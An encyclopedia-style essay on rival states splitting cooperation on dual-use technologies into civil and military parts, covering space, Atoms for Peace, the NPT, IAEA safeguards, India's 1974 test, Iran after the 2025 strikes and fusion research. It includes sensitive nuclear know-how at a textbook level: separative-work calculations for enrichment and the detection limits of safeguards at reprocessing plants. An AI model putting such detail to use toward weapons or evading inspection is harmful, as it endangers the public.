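# Splitting cooperation on dual-use technologies into civil and military parts

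## What a civil–military split is and why rivals try it

Rival states have often worked together on the civil uses of a technology while competing over its military uses. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data from their weather satellites while both were also photographing each other's missile sites from orbit. The agreement did not require either government to give up anything on the military side. Rivals have made similar arrangements for nuclear power, fusion research and crewed spaceflight.

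In a civil–military split, rivals cooperate on a technology's civil uses and leave its military uses outside the agreement. This differs from arms control, in which states agree to limit the weapons themselves. A split makes sense only for dual-use technology, which has both civil and military applications. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe (2023) say in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. They point out that even a net for clearing debris out of orbit closely resembles a weapon for taking down satellites.

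Treaties often mark the permitted side of a split with the phrase "peaceful purposes". The space treaties don't define it, and states have read it in two ways. If peaceful means non-military, armed forces must stay out. If it means non-aggressive, they may do anything short of unlawful force, including operating spy satellites. The United States has long preferred "non-aggressive", while the Soviet Union at first argued for "non-military". Cesari, Blount and Salmeri, in *Peaceful Purposes*, a set of commentaries from the International Institute of Space Law, trace part of the confusion to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, whose binding articles contain the phrase only once. Article IV reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes". In orbit around the Earth, it forbids only the stationing of nuclear arms and other weapons of mass destruction. Spy satellites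 are therefore lawful, but military bases on the Moon are not. Soldiers may still take part in scientific research on the Moon, because the treaty restricts what is done there rather than who does it.

### Relative gains

Rivals have ordinary reasons to cooperate. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), a study for the US Congress, lists several: more science from the same missions, a better view of a secretive rival's programme, an open channel between the two countries, and a display of goodwill for the rest of the world to see. The main worry about cooperating was that Moscow would acquire American technology of military value.

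That worry is a special case of a more general problem. A state's absolute gains are what it gains, and its relative gains are what it gains compared with its rival. Suppose a joint project is worth 3 units to state A and 5 units to state B. Judged by absolute gains, both should join. But if both can turn their gains into arms at the same rate, B gets a military lead of 5 − 3 = 2 units. If each unit of that lead reduces A's security by 2 units, A ends up with 3 − (2 × 2) = −1, so it does better to stay out.

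Confining the project to civil uses is meant to keep its gains from being turned into arms. Let *s* be the share of the gains that reaches the armed forces on each side. A's result is now 3 − 4*s*. A keeps the full 3 if nothing leaks, still has 1 if half leaks, and breaks even when *s* reaches 0.75. So the split can be imperfect, at least between mild rivals. Between bitter ones it must be much tighter. If A loses 10 units of security instead of 2 for each unit of B's lead, A should leave as soon as *s* passes 0.15. A should also be warier if only B has a military programme able to use the results. Nothing on A's side then offsets B's gain, so all 5 units of it count, and at the original loss of 2 per unit the break-even point falls from 0.75 to 0.3.

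Scholars of international relations have debated how often the sum comes out negative. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued for the realist view that states are less willing to cooperate than liberal theorists suppose because no authority stands above them. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that states care about relative gains because of the constraints they face, not because of a fixed taste for being ahead. In the example above, the value A places on a unit of lead would then depend on A's situation, such as how likely war is, and could change within a few years. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less once there are more than two competitors.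 In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it.

The Cold War was close to a two-state contest, where both sides of the relative-gains debate expect worry about a rival's gains to hinder cooperation. Even so, Snidal's argument that this worry matters less when more states are involved had some force, because refusing to cooperate denies a rival little if it has other partners. The Office of Technology Assessment observed that the Soviet Union was already working with other Western countries on space research, so Washington would have found it hard to stop the flow of information without isolating itself.

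### Spillover

Spillover, the *s* of the example, is the passage of knowledge, material or skill from civil cooperation into a military programme. Officials saw the danger early. In January 1964 James Webb, the head of NASA, sent President Johnson a report on possible joint work with Moscow towards a Moon landing. Webb warned in his covering letter (*US-USSR Cooperation in Space Research Programs*, 1964) that space technology was "in some measure interchangeable" with technology of military interest. The report's guidelines were in effect an attempt to keep both the surplus and the leakage small. Each side's obligations should be well defined and comparable, and no exchange touching on security should take place unless the Soviet side gave "certain, comparable, and verifiable information" in return. The United States should also enter no project that left it dependent on Soviet performance.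 This was a reasonable precaution, since Soviet scientists had by then missed the deadlines for most of what they had promised under an earlier agreement.

Know-how is much harder to trace than material, which can be weighed and counted. After American and Soviet crews docked their spacecraft in orbit in 1975, some American observers believed Soviet engineers had picked up valuable information on command and control, as well as American methods of managing very complex systems. Others thought the Soviets had learned little that could hurt the United States. The Congressional Research Service reported in 1980 that it had no evidence of harm to either side. Both views were possible because nobody could say what Soviet engineers would have worked out without the mission.

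A purely civil project can also free up money for arms if it saves a government the cost of a programme it would otherwise have paid for alone. Inspections and export licences can't prevent this. The size of the effect depends on the size of the project, and most civil projects between rivals have been small compared with their military budgets.

### Distinguishability and integration

Whether outsiders can see a technology crossing from civil to military use depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe reduce this to two properties. One is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civil use. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, while many military drones look the same as commercial ones. They judge distinguishability by physical features, how far the military and civil versions share a development path, how armed forces deploy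 the technology, and how quickly someone could convert a civil version into a weapon. The harder it is to tell the uses apart, the more monitoring a state needs before it can trust a promise.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civil economy use a technology. Long-range rockets are expensive and have two uses, nuclear strike and space launch, so their integration is low. Drones are cheap and widely used, so their integration is high. An inspector checking that a factory isn't arming its drones also sees how the host country would build its other military drones, and perhaps the power systems that its companies sell abroad. Monitoring therefore reveals more when integration is high, while distinguishability determines how much monitoring an agreement needs.

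Vaynman and Volpe tested the idea on 24 technologies, a list meant to include every weapon and weapon platform that states have used in the modern era. Some of these changed character over time, so the list yields 29 episodes.

| Can outsiders tell military from civil use? | How widely used? | Expected obstacle to an agreement | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrowly | Little | 2 |
| No | Narrowly | Cheating is hard to detect, but states can tolerate inspectors | 6 |
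| Yes | Widely | Inspectors would see too much, but states can manage with few or none | 16 |
| No | Widely | Both problems at once: the "dead zone" | 5 |

The most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that moved from one row to another. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. Because Soviet space launchers and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while the space launchers had grown larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the strategic arms agreements of that decade limited the missiles.

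Satellites, by contrast, became harder to separate into civil and military uses. In the 1960s American analysts were confident that they could spot a bomb in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty bans such bombs without providing for verification. Satellites then took on many more military and commercial jobs, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 all failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could disclose too much. The collapse of détente is a less likely explanation, because the talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a missile treaty that June.

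States reached agreements on three of the six narrowly used technologies whose civil and military uses were hard to tell apart: nuclear, chemical and early biological technology. They reached none on early long-range rockets, firearms before the nineteenth century or hypersonic vehicles. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so nuclear inspectors have to go inside. Such inspections can be bearable because they reveal little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West German officials complained that Soviet inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but they raised no security risk beyond the civil nuclear programme.

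When a technology was widely used but its military and civilian versions were easy to tell apart, states often limited the military versions without allowing inspections. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the great powers' warships without joint monitoring because foreign intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction. When states wanted closer checks, as in the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, they restricted when and where inspectors could go.

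The five episodes in the dead zone are cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone as well.

These results need some caution because Vaynman and Volpe both scored the technologies and judged the outcomes, with only "high" and "low" to choose from. They also treat firearms and hypersonic vehicles as neutral cases because other factors made agreement unattractive, and two of the four groups are very small. On the other hand, as Vaynman and Volpe explain in the online appendix, they left out components and supporting technologies such as semiconductors, satellite navigation and railways. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone, and no state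 has seriously tried to limit them, so including them would have made the theory look better than it deserves.

A larger limit of the theory is that it explains when states manage to limit arms, and a joint civil project may need much less. A government that shares weather data needs no proof that its partner has stopped flying spy satellites, because the partner never promised to stop. It only has to watch what it hands over. Space technology, for example, has been in the dead zone since 1970, yet the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on civil cooperation in space in 1972 and carried out their joint docking three years later, in the same decade as the first failed talks on anti-satellite weapons. Distinguishability becomes decisive when civil cooperation comes with a promise about weapons, as when a country that supplies reactors wants assurance that the fuel will not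 be used in bombs. Integration matters even without such a promise, because know-how in a widely used technology can reach more military programmes.

### Four questions about any split

A particular split can be understood by asking where the line between civil and military work is, who checks it, what can cross it, and what happens to the cooperation in a political crisis.

The line between civil and military may separate activities, as on the Moon, or facilities, or pieces of knowledge. Even allies draw it differently. The Office of Technology Assessment found that France treated a technology as militarily sensitive only if it had a direct military application, while American definitions were much broader. Critics complained that the Pentagon's list of militarily critical technologies was too long and too vague to apply.

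The job of checking that cooperation stays civil may fall to international inspectors, each government's own licensing officials, or nobody in particular. In American space cooperation with Moscow, scientists and agencies did much of the checking themselves by censoring their own proposals before formal review. The military usefulness of what is shared also varies. A cloud photograph reveals little, but engineers who spend years designing a docking mechanism together may learn a great deal, and nuclear fuel may itself be usable in a weapon.

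American–Soviet cooperation in space rose and fell with relations between the two governments. It peaked in the mid-1970s, shrank to very little by the end of the decade, and lost its formal basis when the 1972 agreement lapsed in 1982. French cooperation with the Soviet Union continued through the same years without a dramatic break. French officials had concluded that the science and the open channel were worth more than the protest they could make by stopping.

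## Atoms for Peace: nuclear power in exchange for inspection

The largest civil–military split of the Cold War concerned nuclear power, and it began as an American offer. On 8 December 1953, in his *Atoms for Peace* speech (1953), President Eisenhower proposed a new international agency to the United Nations General Assembly. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993), he suggested that all the nuclear nations give the agency weapons-grade uranium and other materials, which it could then share with other countries for uses such as farming and medicine.

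According to Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower*, a commentary on the speech, Eisenhower wanted worldwide agreement on peaceful nuclear energy, an end to an arms race that was reducing domestic spending, and a way to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. He also saw relative gains as a reason to cooperate. In his diary two days after the speech, he reckoned that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position, because its stockpile was so much larger.

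Soviet diplomats objected in 1954 that reactors run for peaceful purposes would also make material for bombs. They were right about the physics, and the arrangement has faced this problem ever since.

The international pool of uranium never amounted to much, because governments preferred to deal with each other directly. In 1954 Congress rewrote American secrecy law so that the government could share civil nuclear technology. Typically a supplier provided a research reactor, fuel and training, and the recipient promised to use them only for peaceful purposes. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) counted more than 2,000 such bilateral agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that suppliers mostly wanted to strengthen allies and court their enemies' enemies, and that worries about nuclear weapons spreading to more states explained very little of who got help.

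The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 with both superpowers as members. Its statute gives it two tasks that are in tension, spreading civil nuclear technology and ensuring, "so far as it is able", that its help serves no military purpose. At first its inspectors could visit only the plants and materials that a state or its supplier had placed under inspection.

### The treaty of 1968

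By the mid-1960s Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and Moscow particularly feared a West German one. The two governments drafted much of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had set off a nuclear explosion before 1967. Every other member promises under Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons.

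Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, under which the agency uses accounting, monitoring and inspection to check that nuclear material stays in declared peaceful use. Safeguards cover all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, including any it has produced itself. Exporters may sell nuclear material and specialised equipment to non-nuclear states only under safeguards. In return, Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information.

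The five nuclear-weapon states accepted no matching duty, so the superpowers never had to open their own programmes to each other and could cooperate in inspecting third countries while building thousands of warheads. This made the treaty much easier for them to sign. It also left the other members with a grievance, since Article VI promised them only negotiations towards disarmament.

The treaty also does not separate civil from military uses exactly. Article II bans nuclear explosives, but the standard safeguards agreement lets a state withdraw material from inspection for a non-explosive military use, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor. The state must tell the IAEA and return the material to safeguards afterwards.

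### Why the line is hard to draw

Nature supplies uranium with about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, the part that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and weapons need roughly 90%. The same centrifuges can produce either. Worse, most of the effort comes early. Engineers measure it in separative work units. They give uranium with a fraction *x* of uranium-235 a value per kilogram

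V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)),

and the work needed is the total value of everything that leaves the plant, waste included, minus the value of what went in.

If a plant starts from natural uranium and discards waste at 0.3%, producing one kilogram of weapons-grade uranium at 90% takes about 193 units of separative work. Twenty kilograms of reactor fuel at 4.5% contain the same amount of uranium-235 and take about 125 units, so a country with that fuel has already done nearly two-thirds of the work. A country with uranium at 60% has done almost all of the work. Making 1.75 kg at 60% takes about 219 units, and enriching that to one kilogram at 90% takes only about 2 more, with waste at 20%.

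Plutonium, the other bomb material, forms inside any reactor that runs on uranium. Chemists dissolve the spent fuel and separate out the plutonium, a process called reprocessing. American scientists first developed reprocessing for the wartime bomb programme and used some of the plutonium in the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium*, 2021). Civil users later adopted it to recycle plutonium as reactor fuel. Some reactor types and short fuel cycles are better suited to making plutonium for weapons, but a reprocessing plant can separate plutonium for either use.

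### How safeguards work

This is the low distinguishability that Vaynman and Volpe describe, and inspectors deal with it by tracking the nuclear material. A state first declares to the IAEA the design of each nuclear plant and the nuclear material in it. Under the original rule, the design was due 180 days before the first material arrived. The current rule, modified Code 3.1, makes it due as soon as the government decides to build. Inspectors then visit the plant to compare it with the declared design and look for undeclared pipes or rooms through which material could leave.

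Once the plant is running, its operator keeps books much as a bank does. Periodically the operator stops and takes stock, and the inspectors close a material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A result near zero is reassuring only if the figures on the right are true. Inspectors count the containers, pick some at random, weigh them and measure their radiation, which exposes an empty or half-empty container. To catch an operator who removes a little from every container, they send samples to a laboratory, where the measurement uncertainty is typically 0.1–1%, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If both are undisturbed, inspectors have an unbroken record, which they call "continuity of knowledge", and need not measure everything again.

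When inspectors find an inconsistency, the agency asks the state to explain it. If the answers don't satisfy the IAEA's 35-country board, the board can find the state in non-compliance and must then report it to the UN Security Council. The inspectors can't stop a violation themselves, so their job is to warn governments early enough for them to act.

These inspections cover declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme, some of it at a site they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement under which a state declares more of its nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit places where it has declared no nuclear material.

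### Eight kilograms and the measurement error

The inspectors' basic unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. An advisory group proposed the IAEA's numerical goals for detection in 1977. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts that the group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and that the agency accepted them as such.

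The goal is hard to meet at a large reprocessing plant. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which at about 1% plutonium contains 8,000 kg of plutonium. If the measurement error on the balance is 1%, the figure the IAEA has long used in planning for such plants, the standard error, σ, over a year is 80 kg, ten times the amount inspectors are looking for.

Errors of this kind make the balance vary around zero even when nobody has taken anything. To keep false alarms to 5%, inspectors should react only when the missing amount exceeds 1.64σ. To have a 95% chance of crossing that threshold, a theft must exceed it by another 1.64σ, for a total of about 3.3σ.

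| How often the balance is closed | Plutonium processed | Standard error at 1% | Smallest theft inspectors would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | about 260 kg (33 significant quantities) |
| Once a month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | about 22 kg (nearly 3) |
| Every 11 days | 243 kg | 2.4 kg | 8 kg (1) |

Closing the balance more often helps less than the table suggests. A badly calibrated instrument gives the same error every month, and an operator could divert slightly less than the threshold each time. The physicist Marvin Miller raised this problem around 1990 and argued that the detection goals were a reasonable test of whether safeguards work. Some fifteen years later, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisited his argument and noted that the agency had kept its goals but no longer applied them everywhere.

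In 2003 Japan disclosed that its smaller plant at Tokai had produced 206 kg less plutonium than its records predicted over a quarter of a century, a gap of about 3%. Japan later recalculated the gap as 59 kg. Nobody showed that any plutonium had gone missing, but the accounts alone could not have ruled it out. Inspectors at such plants rely heavily on cameras, seals and their own permanent presence, so even an honest government has to accept extensive monitoring.

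### India's peaceful explosion

India committed the first serious breach of the arrangement without falsifying accounts, because nobody was checking them. In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it, hence the name CIRUS (Canada–India Reactor, US). India promised to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes. The agreement came before the IAEA existed and gave no one a right to inspect. India then built its own reprocessing plant nearby, with the help of published chemistry, and took plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel.

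On 18 May 1974 India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The phrase was more plausible then than it sounds now, because both superpowers had programmes to dig canals and free trapped gas with nuclear explosives, and Article V of the NPT promised members the benefits of such blasts. India, however, had refused to join the treaty. Canada had warned Indian leaders in 1971 that it would treat any nuclear explosion as a breach of their agreement, and it froze its aid within days of the test. The two countries disagreed about what "peaceful" meant, and they had not agreed on anyone who could settle the dispute.

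The exporters responded by tightening the terms of sale. In August 1974 a committee of NPT exporters published a "trigger list" of goods that they would sell only under safeguards. In 1975 seven supplier countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, which had not joined the NPT, began meeting quietly in London. The group, known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published its guidelines in 1978. Buyers had to explicitly renounce nuclear explosions for any purpose, accept safeguards, physically guard the material and get consent before passing it on. Suppliers also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

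Under American pressure, France soon dropped the sale of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. After the discoveries in Iraq, the group decided in 1992 that its members would sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. It also added a control list for dual-use equipment.

The superpowers' cooperation on this point lasted. The suppliers' group did not meet between 1978 and 1991, but American and Soviet officials held regular talks on proliferation through much of the 1980s, because neither side gained from a new nuclear state nearby. Many developing countries, however, saw the group as a cartel withholding what Article IV had promised them. The group weakened its case in 2008 when it exempted India, which was still outside the treaty, from the rule on full safeguards.

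### Do civil programmes lead to bombs?

India's test could have been a rare failure or a typical result of civil nuclear help. Statistical studies by political scientists appear to contradict each other on this question.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, compared his more than 2,000 civil agreements with which countries started weapons programmes and which succeeded. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a programme and more likely to succeed, especially when they faced threats to their security. The link also held for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. He argues that civil help makes a bomb cheaper, which tempts leaders in a crisis to pursue one. Short case studies of India and Pakistan supported this explanation.

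Four critics replied in the same journal with *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, gave a narrower account in his book *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), where he traced the danger to "sensitive" help, meaning enrichment or reprocessing plants, bomb designs, or weapons-grade material.

*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, 2014) found that states receiving IAEA technical aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is an uncomfortable result for an agency that provides both aid and inspections, but the association does not show whether the aid or the interest in weapons came first.

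Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries that generate nuclear electricity, or are building reactors to do so, are not significantly more likely than others to seek the bomb. Among countries that did have weapons programmes, those with nuclear power were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepts that a power programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, but argues that it also creates political obstacles. Foreign purchases, visible reactors and safeguards give intelligence agencies plenty to watch, which makes them more likely to discover a parallel military programme. Sanctions also hurt more when a country depends on foreign companies to keep its reactors running.

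South Korea fits this account well. In the mid-1970s Washington threatened to withhold financing for a power reactor, and Seoul gave up its French reprocessing plant.

Much of the disagreement comes from scholars counting different things. CIRUS, a research reactor supplied under a bilateral agreement, counts as civil help in Fuhrmann's data, but it made no electricity and so falls outside Miller's question about nuclear power. Of the nine states that now have nuclear weapons, only India and Pakistan were running commercial power reactors before they had a bomb, and neither took its first bomb material from them. Pakistan's came from a secret centrifuge plant, built with designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from a civil enrichment project in the Netherlands. Miller also notes that earlier statistical studies, including those by Fuhrmann and by Brown and Kaplow, often show a surprisingly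 weak link between nuclear power and weapons.

The direction of causation is harder to establish. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to collect civil agreements, both for the training and as cover, and this would produce Fuhrmann's pattern even if the help led no government to want one. Controlling for threats and alliances removes only part of the problem, because researchers can't measure secret intentions. The sample is also small. Only a couple of dozen countries have ever seriously explored a weapons programme, so a few disputed start dates can change an estimate, and a finding of no significant difference doesn't rule out a modest effect.

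The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Skills, research reactors and above all fuel-cycle plants can help a state towards a bomb, but power reactors usually don't if they are inspected and the supplier can cut off the fuel. Miller attributes these restraints largely to governments that acted because they feared proliferation. His result therefore applies to nuclear trade with safeguards and supplier pressure, and gives little reassurance about trade without them.

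### Iran after the strikes of 2025

Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974. Iran has always insisted its nuclear programme is peaceful, while the IAEA and Western governments believe it had an organised weapons programme until 2003. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, mainly because it had failed to explain signs of undeclared nuclear material at several sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

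The strikes badly damaged or destroyed the three enrichment plants known to be working and ended the inspectors' measurements. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. At 60% it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities of 25 kg each. A year later the agency could not determine the size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile. It had seen vehicles coming and going at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material, but only in commercial satellite images.

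Inspectors regained some access for a few months. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation in July 2025, then agreed in Cairo that September on inspection procedures. By November, according to the IAEA's statement to its board (2025), inspectors had visited many of the facilities that the strikes had not hit. On 20 November the board passed another resolution criticizing Iran, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day. A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026, two days after talks in Geneva that the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, had attended as an adviser. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

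On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Reuters). Russia, China and Niger voted against. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had argued in a joint statement that the board had put off this step for more than a year and got less cooperation in return (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, UK government, 2026).

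In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador, Najafi (2026), answered that Iran had suspended nothing and that bombing had made inspection "materially impossible". He cited international treaty law, which lets a state suspend an obligation that events have made impossible to perform, and pointed out that the IAEA had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons. The argument has some force for a collapsed enrichment hall in a country under threat of attack. It is weaker for the 13 declared facilities that escaped the 2025 strikes, since inspectors returned to many of them that autumn. Grossi maintains that nothing technical prevents visits even to the damaged sites.

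Najafi also said that the agency had never reported the diversion of "one gram" of Iranian material. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) said there was "no credible civilian justification" for so much highly enriched uranium. Both statements can be true, because safeguards establish where declared material is and the NPT sets no upper limit on enrichment. A state can therefore enrich uranium almost to weapons grade without diverting any of it. Whether that still counts as peaceful depends on what other governments think the uranium is for. Once Israel and the United States had decided that it was not for peaceful use, the absence of any reported diversion no longer protected the plants.

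Bombing the plants damaged the inspection system as well as the programme. The list of facilities and designs that a state gives the IAEA would also help an air force choose targets. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in November Iran complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and stressed the need for confidentiality. Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan just before the 2025 strikes. Inspectors were due to see it on the day the bombing began, and the agency still does not know exactly where it is.

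Bushehr is a power reactor, and Russia supplies its fuel at 4.5% enrichment. Attacks in the spring of 2026 damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor, but inspectors returned in early June and again in September. By 19 November, it was the only place they had inspected in the latest quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Inspections have continued at the kind of plant that worries other governments least, but have stopped where the missing uranium might be.

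In September, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal*, 2026), and they were still debating the idea in mid-November (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Article X allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A country that leaves keeps the skills it gained as a member but no longer has a duty under the treaty to admit inspectors. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

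## Fusion research: a line drawn inside one science

Power reactors such as Bushehr split heavy atoms, while fusion joins light ones, usually the hydrogen isotopes deuterium and tritium. Joining these two releases energy and a fast neutron. The same reaction supplies much of the energy of a hydrogen bomb. Since the early 1950s, physicists have tried to control it to generate electricity, by two main routes. Rival governments began sharing their work on one route in 1958 but kept much of the other secret until the 1990s. The line divided knowledge into shared and secret parts, and each government's own classification officers enforced it.

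### Magnets and lasers

Atomic nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must reach roughly 100 million degrees before enough of them fuse. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from the nuclei. It must also be dense enough, for long enough, to give back more energy than it loses. The British engineer John Lawson put this condition into a formula. For deuterium and tritium, *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) gives the usual figure as

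*n* × *τ* ≥ 10¹⁴ seconds per cubic centimetre,

where *n* is the number of nuclei per cubic centimetre and *τ* is the time for which the plasma holds its heat.

Magnetic fusion uses magnetic fields to keep a plasma off the walls of its chamber. At 10¹⁴ nuclei per cubic centimetre, the plasma is far thinner than air, so it has to hold its heat for a relatively long time, about a second.

In laser fusion, the best-known form of inertial confinement, powerful beams crush a pellet of frozen fuel. The fuel's inertia alone holds it together for about a ten-billionth of a second. With *τ* that small, *n* must reach at least 10²⁴, about 17 times the density of the frozen fuel. Designers aim for hundreds of times the frozen density, so that much of the fuel burns before the pellet flies apart.

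A hydrogen bomb also depends on compression. X-rays from a fission explosion crush a separate package of fusion fuel. In one common form of laser fusion, the beams heat the inside of a tiny metal can, called a hohlraum, and X-rays from its walls crush the fuel pellet inside. This is similar enough that data on how X-rays flow through matter, or how a collapsing shell becomes unstable, could help a bomb designer. The United States ran some inertial fusion experiments with underground nuclear explosions in Nevada. A magnetically confined plasma is much too thin to explode, and bombs contain nothing like it.

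### The opening of magnetic fusion

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all began controlled fusion research in secret. *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion* (2001), an account of the work at Moscow's Kurchatov Institute, says that the main motive in both Moscow and Washington was fear of falling behind in weapons. Fusion neutrons can turn uranium into plutonium, so a working device might have supplied bomb material.

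On 26 April 1956 Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet nuclear programme, described his country's fusion experiments to about 300 physicists at Harwell, Britain's main nuclear research centre. His lecture, *The possibility of producing thermonuclear reactions in a gaseous discharge* (1956), included equations and high-speed photographs. It contained few surprises for the British, who had been trying similar experiments. According to ITER's *60 years ago*, many Western officials were wary, and some Americans suspected a trick to make naive physicists give away secrets. Kurchatov's motives remain uncertain, but he probably thought the problem too big for one country, and he seems to have enjoyed showing that Soviet science had caught up.

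Western governments did not rush to follow. According to Hansard (1956), the record of the British Parliament, the minister R. A. Butler told MPs three weeks after the lecture that it did not require "any special acceleration" of declassification. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2002) shows that in 1955 American officials released little more than the fact that the fusion programme existed and where it was. They declassified much of the basic theory in 1957 and the whole magnetic programme in 1958, except for any fusion device with "a weapons application". Because of that exception, laser fusion was secret when it emerged a few years later.

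In September 1958 fusion scientists from East and West compared results at a United Nations conference in Geneva. Secrecy had led them to duplicate each other's work, and they had tried strikingly similar devices. They learned that a power reactor was much further off than they had hoped. One British delegate concluded that they might as well "dismiss as fantasy any idea that there is a short cut", according to *Fusion Divided* (2024), a history of European fusion research.

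In 1958 some managers at CERN, the European physics centre in Geneva, wanted to explore a joint fusion programme with Euratom, the new European atomic energy organisation. Britain, which was ahead of its neighbours and so had more to lose, resisted. CERN's study group set up a useful exchange of reports but no joint programme, and Britain built its own fusion laboratory at Culham.

### The thermometer in Moscow

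At a conference in Novosibirsk in August 1968, Soviet physicists presented results from T-3, a tokamak at the Kurchatov Institute. A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber that holds plasma in place using magnetic coils and a current through the plasma. The physicists reported a temperature of about 10 million degrees and said the plasma had kept its heat for more than 10 milliseconds, ten times longer than in any other machine.

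Many Western physicists doubted the temperature the Soviet team reported. The team had calculated it indirectly, from the plasma's effect on the magnetic field, and a small number of very fast electrons could have made the reading too high. The British had reason to be careful, since Harwell had made hopeful claims about its own fusion machine, ZETA, in 1958 and soon had to retract them.

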